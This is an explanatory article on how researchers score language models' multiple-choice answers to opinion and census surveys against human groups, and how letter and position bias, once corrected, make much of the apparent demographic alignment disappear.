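# How correcting letter bias makes language models' apparent demographic alignment disappear

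## How a language model is surveyed and scored against human groups

Researchers now give multiple-choice questions from opinion polls to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They compare a model's answers with those of human groups, such as conservatives, wealthy people or residents of a particular country, and report which groups the model resembles most.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that much of this apparent resemblance comes from the format of the survey. The models' answers depended heavily on the order of the options and the letters beside them. When the researchers averaged each model's answers over many orders, most models gave nearly equal probability to every option, whatever the question. Most differences between models disappeared, and the models were closest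 to the groups whose answers were most evenly spread.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced the procedure in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), along with OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied the procedure to 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, a yearly demographic survey by the US Census Bureau. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) counts the procedure among the most popular ways of getting survey answers from a model.

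### From a question to an answer distribution

One question on the 2019 census form, which the census data archive IPUMS USA reproduces, is "What is Person 1's sex?", with two boxes, Male and Female. To give a language model a question like this, the researchers turn it into four lines of text: "Question: What is this person's sex?", "A. Male", "B. Female" and "Answer:". The model has to continue the text from there.

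A language model continues text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a single character. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "Answer:", the tokens of interest are "A" and "B". Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" a probability of 0.20. The other 0.20 goes to everything else that could follow, such as a line break or the word "The". The researchers drop that remainder and rescale the two letters so that they sum to one:

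$$P(\text{Male}) = \frac{0.60}{0.60+0.20} = 0.75, \qquad P(\text{Female}) = \frac{0.20}{0.60+0.20} = 0.25$$

These two numbers are the model's answer distribution for the question, and this way of obtaining them is called the first-token method. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues illustrate it with another census question, whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months. "A" (yes) has a probability of 0.82 and "B" (no) has 0.11, which rescale to 0.88 and 0.12. Asking the model the question many thousands of times, letting it draw its next token at random, and counting the "A" and "B" replies would give the same figures, but reading the probabilities directly takes only one pass.

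Rescaling hides how likely the model was to answer with a letter at all. A model that gave "A" 0.03 and "B" 0.01 would also end up at 0.75 and 0.25, even though it was very unlikely to answer with either letter. Santurkar and colleagues checked for this and found that the answer letters together held at least 30% of the probability on average, which they judged enough for the distributions to be meaningful. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had to add the instruction "Please respond with a single letter." for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's interface showed them only the five most probable tokens, and without the instruction, on most questions, none of the five was an answer letter.

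When a company's interface doesn't return a probability for an answer letter, both research groups assign it either the probability left over from the returned tokens or the lowest probability among those tokens, whichever is smaller. Santurkar and colleagues point out that this is an upper bound on the true value. They also remove the "Refused" option, which many Pew questions include, before rescaling the probabilities, and compare refusals separately.

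A human group's answer distribution is the share of the group that chose each option, often weighted to correct for some kinds of people being over- or under-represented in the sample. For sex, the American Community Survey's *Demographic and Housing Estimates* for 2019 put the US population at 49.2% male and 50.8% female.

Those figures also show why researchers compare whole distributions. If they kept only the most common answer, the United States would come out as "Female", and so would a country where 99% of people were women. A model's top choice is enough to grade an exam question, which has a correct option, but an opinion poll measures how a population divides. The comparison treats the human and model distributions as the same kind of object, even though the human one comes from many people who each ticked one box, while the model's comes from a single prompt and expresses how uncertain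 the next token is.

It also matters which kind of model answers. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model, such as OpenAI's davinci or Meta's Llama 2. They can then train it further to follow instructions, using example answers written by people and often people's ratings of the model's own answers. The result is an instruction-tuned model, such as text-davinci-003 or Llama 2 Chat. When the ratings steer the training through trial and error, the technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Since the second stage brings in a new and much smaller set of people, surveying a model before and after it seems like a natural way to detect their influence. Santurkar and colleagues surveyed four base models and five tuned ones, and the published version of the census study by Dominguez-Olmedo and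 colleagues covers 43 models of both kinds.

### Letter bias and position bias

The invented model put 0.75 on "Male" when that was option A. When the options are swapped, so that the prompt lists "A. Female" and "B. Male", the model still puts 0.75 on "A". The content of the options had no effect on its choice of letter, yet the population it seemed to describe changed from three-quarters male to three-quarters female.

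Two tendencies could produce this. One is letter bias, where the model favours an option because of its label, such as "A", wherever it appears in the list. The other is position bias, where the model favours an option because of its place in the list, such as first, whatever its label. In an ordinary prompt "A" always comes first, so nobody can tell the two apart. In a 2025 study, *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, researchers moved the correct answers to exam questions through all four places and found that some models avoided D, but they could not say whether the cause was the letter or the last place.

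Separating letter bias from position bias requires varying the letters and the order of the answers independently. For the sex question, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used four layouts. "Male" appears on either the first or the second line, labeled either "A" or "B", and "Female" takes the other line and letter. Averaged over the four layouts, each letter appears equally often on each line and beside each answer. Any remaining preference for "A" is then letter bias, and any remaining preference for the first line is position bias.

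Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, measured bias with exam questions by computing, for each letter, how often a model was right when the correct answer had that letter. A model without bias would do equally well on all four letters, so the standard deviation of the four success rates measures bias. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points with the usual prompt. It was almost the same, 5.1, when the researchers shuffled the letters, so that "B" might label the first option and "A" the third. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out the option it chose, which suggests that the letters caused the bias.

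The evidence is less consistent across models. Zheng and colleagues found that some, such as llama-30B, kept a pronounced bias after the letters were removed, and they describe position bias as present but irregular. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) reports a rerun of one of their shuffling tests, but the change in bias varied so much between models that the result was inconclusive. Replacing A to D with rare symbols did not help much, since the models still favoured some symbols over others. The safest conclusion is that both biases exist, that letter bias is often the larger, and that their relative strength depends on the model.

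A model's bias toward choosing "A" causes wrong answers on an exam, but an opinion survey has no wrong answers, so the same bias looks like an opinion.

### Measuring spread and distance

Normalised entropy measures how evenly an answer distribution is spread, without regard to which options are popular. For a question with $k$ options and probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, it is

$$H(P) = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

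The sum is the entropy of information theory. Dividing it by its maximum, $\log k$, puts questions with different numbers of options on one scale, from 0 (all probability on one option) to 1 (the uniform distribution, with equal probability on every option). The invented model's split of 0.75 to 0.25 has a normalised entropy of 0.81. A split of 99 to 1 has 0.08, and the actual census split on sex has 0.9998. Swapping "Male" and "Female" changes none of these values, so entropy alone cannot be used to determine which group's answers a model's answers resemble.

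For that one needs a distance between two distributions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, on the census questions, most of whose options have no natural order. For a model distribution $P$ and a human distribution $Q$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Identical distributions give 0, and larger values mean less similarity. With logarithms to base 2, the invented model compared with the census gives

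$$0.75\log_2\frac{0.75}{0.492} + 0.25\log_2\frac{0.25}{0.508} \approx 0.456 - 0.256 = 0.200$$

Swapping the model and the census gives 0.220 because KL divergence is not symmetric, so a study has to fix the direction in advance. The census study puts the model first and averages the divergence over its 25 questions.

When the second distribution is uniform, KL divergence can be calculated directly from entropy: $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, U) = \log k \times (1 - H(P))$. For the invented model, this is 1 × (1 − 0.81), or about 0.19. (Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues print the factor as $k$, but the algebra gives $\log k$.) A group whose answers are more evenly spread is therefore closer to uniform.

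The answers to opinion questions usually have an order, such as from "A great deal" to "Not at all", but KL divergence doesn't depend on that order. In an example from Santurkar and colleagues, everyone in a group answers "A great deal", one model puts all its probability on "A fair amount", and another puts all of it on "Not at all". The first model is closer to the group, yet KL divergence is infinite for both.

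They therefore use the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth spread along the scale, with the options one step apart, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the number of steps. In the example just given, all the earth moves one step for the first model and three steps for the second, so the distances are 1 and 3. When the options are in a row, a quicker way to compute the distance is to keep a running total of each distribution from the left and sum the absolute gaps between the two totals after each option.

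One OpinionQA question is about how much a lack of regulation of major corporations contributes to economic inequality. It has four options besides refusal. The shares below are invented.

| Option | Human group | Model | Gap between running totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A fair amount | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Not too much | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Not at all | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

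The gaps sum to 0.50. Moving the group's excess of 0.20 on "A great deal" gives the same total, since 0.10 moves two steps and 0.10 moves three.

### The alignment score

The alignment score of Santurkar and colleagues turns this distance into a number between 0 and 1. With $N$ options in a row, the largest possible distance is $N-1$, when one distribution sits entirely at the top of the scale and the other entirely at the bottom. They divide by that maximum, subtract the result from 1, and average over all questions $q$ in a set $Q$:

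$$\mathcal{A}(D_1, D_2; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{WD}(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

For the question in the table, the score is 1 − 0.50/3, or 0.83. When a question has only two options, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the two distributions' shares for one option, so the invented model's answer on sex scores 1 − (0.75 − 0.492), or 0.74. Over a survey of these two questions, the model's alignment score with the group would be 0.79, assuming that the group has the same sex ratio as the country. Some questions list a hedge such as "Neither good nor bad" as the last option, although it does not belong at the far end of the scale. The researchers place the hedge at the average of the other options, so if "Very good" is 1 and "Very bad" is 2, the hedge is 1.5.

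A higher alignment score in the OpinionQA results means a closer match, while a higher KL divergence in the census results means a worse one.

"Alignment" here means only how closely a model's answers resemble those of a particular group, so a model can score well with one group and badly with another. In AI research, the word usually refers to whether a system is safe or does what its developers or users intend. Santurkar and colleagues note that a high score is not always desirable, since a group may hold racist views.

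## OpinionQA and the groups that models seemed to match

Santurkar and colleagues used the alignment score to find which groups of Americans nine language models most resembled. The base models' answers were closest to those of respondents who were poor, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic. The answers of OpenAI's tuned models seemed to have shifted toward those of liberal, educated and wealthy people, which suggested that the raters a company hires could change whose views its model's answers reflect.

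Researchers still use the method. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) scores newer open models on OpinionQA group by group, and *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses OpinionQA's Wasserstein distance for questions with a ten-point scale.

### The polls, the groups and the models

OpinionQA's 1,498 questions come from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between April 2017 and July 2021. Each poll focused on a subject such as guns, driverless vehicles, trust in science, race or privacy, and drew between 2,524 and 10,221 responses. The respondents belong to Pew's American Trends Panel, which has about 10,000 members. Pew recruits them through randomly chosen addresses and pays them to take part.

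Santurkar and colleagues changed the wording of Pew's questions as little as they could. They rewrote questions that referred to earlier ones so that each stood alone, since a model gets each question separately. They left out questions whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer, and they kept the answer options in Pew's order.

The 60 groups come from 12 characteristics: region, sex, age, education, race, citizenship, marital status, religion, religious attendance, party, income and political ideology. The groups overlap, so a widowed Catholic Republican belongs to at least three of them.

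OpenAI made six of the nine models and AI21 Labs made three. The base models are OpenAI's ada and davinci and AI21's j1-grande and j1-jumbo. The tuned models are OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 and AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta. OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on human-written answers, and used reinforcement learning from human feedback for text-davinci-003.

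### Which groups came out on top

None of the models matched the US population well. All 60 groups were closer to the overall population than any model was. Most models were about as far from the overall population as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

The scores for individual groups produced the better-known findings. A selection for five of OpenAI's models:

| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
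|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.764 | 0.708 |
| Less than high school | 0.835 | 0.801 | 0.714 | 0.750 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.712 | 0.766 | 0.716 |
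| Aged 18–29 | 0.828 | 0.795 | 0.714 | 0.764 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.707 | 0.752 | 0.698 |

All four base models scored highest with moderates, people earning under $30,000 and people who had not finished high school. On religion, ada scored 0.823 with Catholics and 0.820 with Protestants, well above its 0.784 with atheists. It scored slightly higher, 0.824, with people who gave their religion as "nothing in particular", a group the paper's summary leaves out.

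The order reverses with text-davinci-003, which matches liberals better than conservatives, the rich better than the poor, and postgraduates better than people without a high school diploma. Santurkar and colleagues attribute this shift to OpenAI's tuned models in general, but their scores show it clearly only in text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. text-davinci-001 matches the education groups almost equally and still matches the poorest respondents best. The smaller text-ada-001 scored 0.707 with conservatives and 0.696 with liberals. AI21's tuned model also behaved like a base model.

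The shift toward liberals is also relative. text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 with liberals, lower than any base model. It appears liberal because its scores with conservatives were even lower. Compared with davinci, its score fell by 0.053 with liberals and 0.090 with conservatives.

Santurkar and colleagues also name groups that every model matched poorly, including people aged 65 or over and the widowed. People over 65 have the lowest score of the four age groups, or tie for it, in eight of the nine models. The exception is text-davinci-003, where they score 0.698 and the 50–64 group scores 0.696. The widowed score lowest by marital status, or tie for lowest, also in eight of the nine models.

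### How small the gaps are

Most of these rankings depend on differences in the second or third decimal place. On a question with two options, the alignment score falls by 0.01 for every percentage point between the model's share for an option and the group's. Ada scores 0.833 with the poorest respondents and 0.807 with the richest, a gap equivalent to 2.6 percentage points on such a question. Text-davinci-003 aligns more with the richest than the poorest, by the equivalent of 1.6 points. Its largest gap between any two of the 60 groups is equivalent to 6 points, between liberals (0.721) and the very conservative (0.661).

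The differences between models are much larger. Moderates score 0.822 with ada and 0.705 with text-davinci-003, a gap of almost 12 points on the same survey responses.

The tables give no margins of error, and some of the groups must be small. A national sample of 2,500 adults contains about 25 people from a religion that makes up 1% of the population. Chance makes the answers of 25 people look more lopsided than those of their whole community, which tends to lower a small group's score a little.

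The best-matched group also changed with the topic. Santurkar and colleagues sorted the questions into 23 topics and counted how often a model's best-matched group overall was also its best match on a given topic. Averaged over the demographic characteristics, this happened on 62% of topics for ada (the most consistent model), 58% for text-davinci-003 and 39% for text-ada-001. On religion, even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives. If a model had absorbed one group's outlook, we would expect that group to be its best match on more topics.

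Prompting the models to answer as members of a group improved their match with that group only modestly. The researchers tested this with 22 groups and 500 questions on which groups often disagree. The prompt presented the group as the model's answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member. Even when the researchers kept the best of the three for each question, scores mostly rose by a similar amount for every group, so the groups a model had matched poorly still scored lower than the others.

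### Internet text and hired raters

Santurkar and colleagues suggest that training on snapshots of the internet made all the base models imitate similar pools of writers. This could explain why the models resemble one another, but not why people who never finished high school rank as their closest match, since they presumably write less of the internet than graduates do.

For OpenAI's tuned models, Santurkar and colleagues point to the people who supplied the feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) recounts that OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write and rate answers for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) includes a survey of these workers, in which 52.6% were Southeast Asian, 31.6% were white and none were 65 or older. Santurkar and colleagues describe the workforce as mostly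 young and college-educated, which fits the tuned models' better match with graduates. They add that widowed and very religious people are probably also hard to recruit for such work.

There is little evidence for this explanation. OpenAI sent its contractors a satisfaction survey along with the demographic one, and 19 of them answered the satisfaction survey. Both percentages correspond to whole numbers of people out of 19, so the Southeast Asian majority was probably ten people. The contractors were rating answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and it is unclear how that would push a model toward the opinions of Americans who earn over $100,000. Santurkar and colleagues say they cannot conclude that their method recovers the make-up of the raters, because OpenAI has not published the data or described the workforce behind its commercial models.

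They also caution that the polls cover only the United States, that respondents may give answers they think are socially acceptable, and that answers to multiple-choice questions may not carry over to ordinary conversation, which is how people actually use these systems. They say they don't regard models as having opinions of their own, and use "opinions" as shorthand for those of the people involved in a model's design. In Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, Santurkar calls OpinionQA "not a benchmark that should be optimized".

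### One shuffle per question

Santurkar and colleagues knew that the order of the options could affect a model's answers, so they repeated the whole analysis with the options shuffled. They drew one random order for each question and used it for all nine models. A question that Pew lists from "A great deal" to "Not at all" might now begin with "A. Not too much". The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so the first option was still "A". The researchers concluded that the ranking of the models and the groups the models matched best stayed largely the same.

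For ada and text-davinci-003, the scores by political ideology support this:

| Political ideology | ada, Pew's order | ada, shuffled | text-davinci-003, Pew's order | text-davinci-003, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.661 | 0.639 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.805 | 0.683 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.811 | 0.705 | 0.687 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.787 | 0.721 | 0.708 |
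| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.779 | 0.711 | 0.703 |

All five groups keep their places in both models. The lead of liberals over conservatives with text-davinci-003 even grows slightly, from 0.038 to 0.047.

Other models are less stable. With AI21's tuned model, the very conservative go from last place (0.778) to first (0.798) after the shuffle. With text-davinci-002, White respondents go from first to fourth of five racial groups. Hindus have the lowest score of the 12 religious groups in Pew's order and tie for the highest after the shuffle. Their own score barely moves, from 0.728 to 0.722, but the other groups' scores fall to that level or below. This matters for the original claims because Santurkar and colleagues had listed Hindus, Muslims and Buddhists as the religious groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched less well.

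They describe the effect on the scores as a small drop for all models. They think this is partly because the human respondents saw the options in Pew's order, and their answers depend on order too. But davinci's scores rose, for example from 0.792 to 0.800 with moderates. Text-davinci-002's score with moderates fell by 0.050, from 0.763 to 0.713, which is almost twice the gap between rich and poor that ada had shown. A single shuffle also brought the base models closer together. Their scores with moderates ranged from 0.792 to 0.822 before the shuffle and from 0.800 to 0.811 after it.

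### Why a stable ranking is weak evidence

Pew's scales often begin with the strongest answer, so in the original order a model that favours "A" looks like a respondent with strong views. Shuffling the options breaks this link, because "A" may then label any of them. If a group had ranked high only because its members tend to choose the first option on Pew's lists, it should lose that high rank after the shuffle.

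Shuffling the answer options once, without averaging over different orders, doesn't remove the bias from any one question. The answers are still skewed toward whichever option is labeled "A".

A ranking of groups can stay the same after the options are shuffled even if the model's answers don't depend on the questions. For example, a survey might have two options for every question, and a model might always give "A" a probability of 0.70. One group splits 55 to 45 on every question, and another splits 80 to 20 in the same direction. The option both majorities prefer comes first on half the questions.

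When the majority's option is "A", the model gives that option a probability of 0.70, so the evenly divided group scores 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 and the more united group scores 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. When the majority's option is "B", the model gives it 0.30, and the divided group scores 0.75 and the united group 0.50. Over the whole survey, the divided group averages 0.80 and the united group 0.70.

If the options are shuffled, "A" still lands on the majority's option about half the time, so the averages are again about 0.80 and 0.70. The ranking is stable because it depends entirely on how evenly each group is divided, not on the model's response to the content of any question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later found the same relationship in the Pew polls. Averaging the model's answers to each question over both orders would have exposed the problem, because each option would have received 0.50.

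We would therefore expect a stable ranking whether a model shares a group's opinions or has no opinions. The example applies best to models whose answers are spread fairly evenly once letter bias is removed, and less directly to text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option.

### Countries instead of demographic groups

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach from American groups to countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The researchers gave the questions to a single model from Anthropic, the AI company where they worked. Anthropic had tuned it with human ratings and with Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles to guide part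 of the training.

Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, averaged over the questions. To compute this distance between a model distribution $P$ and a country's distribution $Q$, one first takes their midpoint, $M = (P+Q)/2$, and then measures how far each of them is from it:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)}$$

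This distance is symmetric and always finite, unlike KL divergence, and lies between 0 and 1 with base-2 logarithms. If a model answers "Male" with probability 0.75 and the US census share is 0.492, the similarity is 0.77. Like KL divergence, the measure does not account for the order of the options.

The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues think this is probably because most of the training text was in English and most of the human ratings came from North Americans. But when they varied the amount of training on human ratings, it had no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched, which doesn't fit well with the ratings being part of the cause.

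Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the model's answers closer to those of the countries where people speak these languages. Asking how someone from a particular country would answer did, but the answers sometimes reflected stereotypes. For example, about 31% of Russians choose "Morally unacceptable" when asked about sex between unmarried adults. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how someone from Russia would answer.

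On some questions the model was also far more one-sided than any public. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy 1.35%. The share of people who chose the economy was 41.2% in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia.

Durmus and colleagues warn that a national average hides disagreement within a country, and that these surveys were not designed for language models. They also shuffled the options while keeping the letters in place. They report that their main conclusions stayed largely the same, but give no scores for this check.

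## The census experiment and the pull of the letter A

A lopsided answer to an opinion poll could come from letter bias or from something the model learned in training, and the answer alone doesn't show which. The American Community Survey makes the difference easier to see because it collects facts about people's lives, some of which divide the population evenly while others hardly divide it at all. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the answers of 43 models with those of the US population. They found that, with the options in their usual order, the spread of a model's answers depended far more on the model than on the content of the question.

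### The questions, the models and the people

The 25 questions cover sex, age, race, citizenship, schooling, health insurance, disability, marriage, military service, work and income. Most keep the Census Bureau's wording and options. The researchers reduced the question on Hispanic origin from five options to "Yes" and "No", and the question on race from 15 options to nine. People write in their age, income, and weeks and hours of work as numbers, so the researchers divided these into ranges for a model to choose from.

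The models range in size from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The base models include OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the Pythia and GPT-Neo series. The tuned models include Llama 2 Chat, Llama 3 Instruct, the text-davinci models and GPT-4.

The human answers come from the anonymised records of about 3.2 million people. In a simple random sample of that size, chance would typically move a share near 50% by about 0.03 percentage points, compared with one point in a poll of 2,500 people. Any sizeable gap between a model's answers and the population's must therefore come from the model or the prompt.

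It is odd to ask "What is this person's sex?" without describing a person, and the standard prompt doesn't mention the United States either. But even a respondent who knew nothing about the person should lean heavily toward "No" when asked whether that person gave birth in the past 12 months. The researchers also tried eight other prompts. In some, they told the model that the question came from the American Community Survey or that it should answer as if it lived in a US household. In others, they addressed the model as "you", added instructions, or laid the question out as a chat or an interview. They tested these prompts only on models with publicly available weights, and the results were very consistent with those from the standard prompt.

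### Entropy that depends on the model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues first tested the base models with the answer options in the Census Bureau's order. They measured the spread of each answer distribution with normalised entropy, which equals 1 when every option is equally likely.

In the population, entropy varies widely from question to question. It is close to 1 for the question about sex and much lower for the one about giving birth, because most people answer "No" to the latter. For any one model, however, entropy was about the same on these two questions and the one about health insurance. Across the rest of the survey, entropy also varied much more from model to model than from question to question.

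Entropy did depend on model size, rising roughly log-linearly, so each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same amount. The larger models were often close to the uniform distribution.

A preference for one letter would produce the same pattern, so these results alone don't show that small models describe a population in which everyone is alike and large models describe a diverse one. Suppose a small model gives "A" a probability of 0.95 on every two-option question, and a large model gives it 0.60. The small model then has an entropy of 0.29 on every question and the large one has 0.97, although neither model's answers depend on the questions' content. The researchers suspected something of this kind, so they measured the preference directly.

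### Measuring A-bias

They put the options of each question through different orders while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, so that every option took its turn beside "A". They then averaged the probability of "A" over all the orders and subtracted the value expected without bias. For a question with $k$ options,

$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{chosen label is "A"}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

The researchers used every possible order for questions with up to six options, or 720 prompts for six options. For longer lists they stopped at 5,000 orders, and for OpenAI's models at 50, because of the cost.

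A model can strongly prefer one answer and still have no A-bias. Suppose it gives "No" a probability of 0.98 on the birth question in either order. The probability of "A" is then 0.98 when it labels "No" and 0.02 when it labels "Yes". The average is 0.50, so the A-bias is zero. The invented model that put 0.75 on "A" whether it stood for "Male" or "Female" has an A-bias of 0.25.

The paper calls the measure an absolute deviation, but the formula keeps the sign, so a model that avoids "A" has a negative A-bias. The possible range also depends on the number of options, so a model that always answers "A" scores 0.50 on the sex question, which has two options, and 0.89 on the race question, which has nine.

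All of the models had substantial A-bias. It was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give the same letter every time. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think this is because only models above a certain size can handle multiple-choice questions in this format. With GPT-2, reversing the order of the two answers to the sex question turns an apparent population of mostly men into one of mostly women.

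The instruction-tuned models, including those trained with human ratings, had about as much A-bias as the base models. This complicates the earlier comparisons on OpinionQA, which treated the difference between a base model and its tuned version as a sign of whose opinions the tuning had introduced.

Not every model favours the letter A. Zheng and colleagues had already found this using 1,000 exam questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) quotes their results, in which llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while gpt-3.5-turbo chose C most often, at 32.3%, and A only 22.5%. A model with a low A-bias can therefore still favour another letter.

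### Separating the letter from the first line

Since "A" always labeled the first option in these prompts, the measured A-bias could include position bias. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters independently of the order of the options, as in the four layouts of the sex question. They collected 3,000 answer distributions per question for GPT-2, GPT-Neo, MPT, Pythia and LLaMA models. They then used one chi-square test to check whether a model chose all letters equally often, and another to check whether it chose all positions in the list equally often.

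Both biases were statistically significant on most questions, but that doesn't mean they were large. With 3,000 draws, the test would almost always detect a 55 to 45 split between two options. Letter bias appeared on more questions than position bias and was very common at every model size, while position bias declined more clearly as models grew. The preference for "A" also tended to be stronger than the preference for the first position, especially in the smaller models.

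The researchers suspected that models favour "A" because it often begins a sentence in English. To test this, they replaced "B" with "I", an even more common first word, and the small models then favoured "I" over "A".

This result exposes a weakness in the first-token method. After "Answer:", the token "A" could be an option label or the start of a phrase such as "A man", and the method counts both as a choice of option A. So part of what looks like a survey response from small models probably reflects ordinary English word frequency.

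To reduce letter bias, the researchers tried labels that are about equally common in English, starting with R, S, N and L. Significant letter bias became somewhat less frequent, but position bias became much stronger in both large and small models. Without a letter that stood out, the models relied more on where an option was in the list. Averaging over different option orders is therefore a more dependable correction than changing the labels.

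### How people respond to order

The order of the options affects people too. They generally favour early options when they read a list and late options when they hear it. *GYROval* cites survey research that attributes the direction of the effect to how the list is presented, and a dissenting view that favouring early options matters little in practice in self-report questionnaires. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a study of models that imitate demographic groups, describes the human effects as generally modest.

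If models reacted to order as people do, the bias could arguably make them more realistic respondents. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do, using nine models that included Llama 2, its chat versions and GPT-3.5. They reversed the options of 271 Pew questions and drew 50 answers from each model for each version. They also tested four other changes known to affect people, such as rewording a question to invite agreement. They took the expected human reactions from earlier studies.

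No model matched the human pattern on all five changes. Larger models were not consistently closer to it either. Reversing the options affected the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model almost twice as much as the 7-billion one.

Two other results further weaken the resemblance to people. Typing errors and scrambled letters don't normally alter people's answers, but they significantly changed every model's. While people with firm opinions are less affected by how a question is asked, seven of the nine models showed no link between how concentrated their original answers were and how much those answers changed.

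The census experiment also shows a more basic difference between people and models. The human effect depends on an option's position, but many of the models still favoured "A" when it was no longer first.

### Order effects in smaller models since 2025

All the models in the census experiment date from 2024 or earlier. Order effects in later studies vary widely in size and sometimes in direction.

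In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) gave nine tuned models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, 25 times in each version. When they reversed the order of the answer options, every model chose the originally first option more often in its new place at the end. Llama 3.1 8B chose it more than 20 times as often. In the other eight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the increase ranged from 5% to 189%.

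This preference for the end of the list is the opposite of what A-bias would produce, perhaps partly because the options had numbers instead of letters. The paper's example keeps "1" beside "Very important", but its description renumbers the list, so it is unclear whether the numbers moved with the options. As a result, we can't tell from the results how much of the preference was due to an option's label and how much to its position.

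Rupprecht and colleagues also counted how often reversing the options left the distribution of a model's 25 answers exactly the same. This happened on 69% of the questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 68% for Mistral 7B, 50% for Llama 3.3 70B, 8% for Llama 3.1 8B and none for Llama 3.2 1B. The test is strict because a model whose answers vary between attempts will fail it even if order has no effect.

Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026), in *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, found a strong preference for the option named first. They took Llama-3.1-Minitaur-8B, a model built to imitate human behaviour, and trained 25 versions of it on posts by different types of social media user. Their questions had no letters at all. One was "Would you rather vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris?", followed by an instruction to answer with one of the two names. Seven of the questions appeared in both orders:

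| Option (and alternative) | Share when named first | Share when named second | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden (Donald Trump) | 82.2% | 43.7% | 38 |
| Kamala Harris (Donald Trump) | 84.6% | 51.8% | 33 |
| Mark Carney (Pierre Poilievre) | 88.6% | 56.1% | 32 |
| Universal healthcare (private) | 82.2% | 63.6% | 19 |
| Environmental protection (economic growth) | 29.1% | 11.0% | 18 |
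| Stricter gun laws (looser) | 80.3% | 66.5% | 14 |
| Bob (John) | 31.4% | 28.3% | 3 |

The content still matters, since Harris leads in both orders and economic growth always beats environmental protection. But Biden wins easily when named first and loses when named second. The entropy of the Harris question is 0.999 in one order and 0.62 in the other, so the same simulated voters look either evenly divided or heavily in favour of Harris. A researcher who used only one order would not see that the results depend on it.

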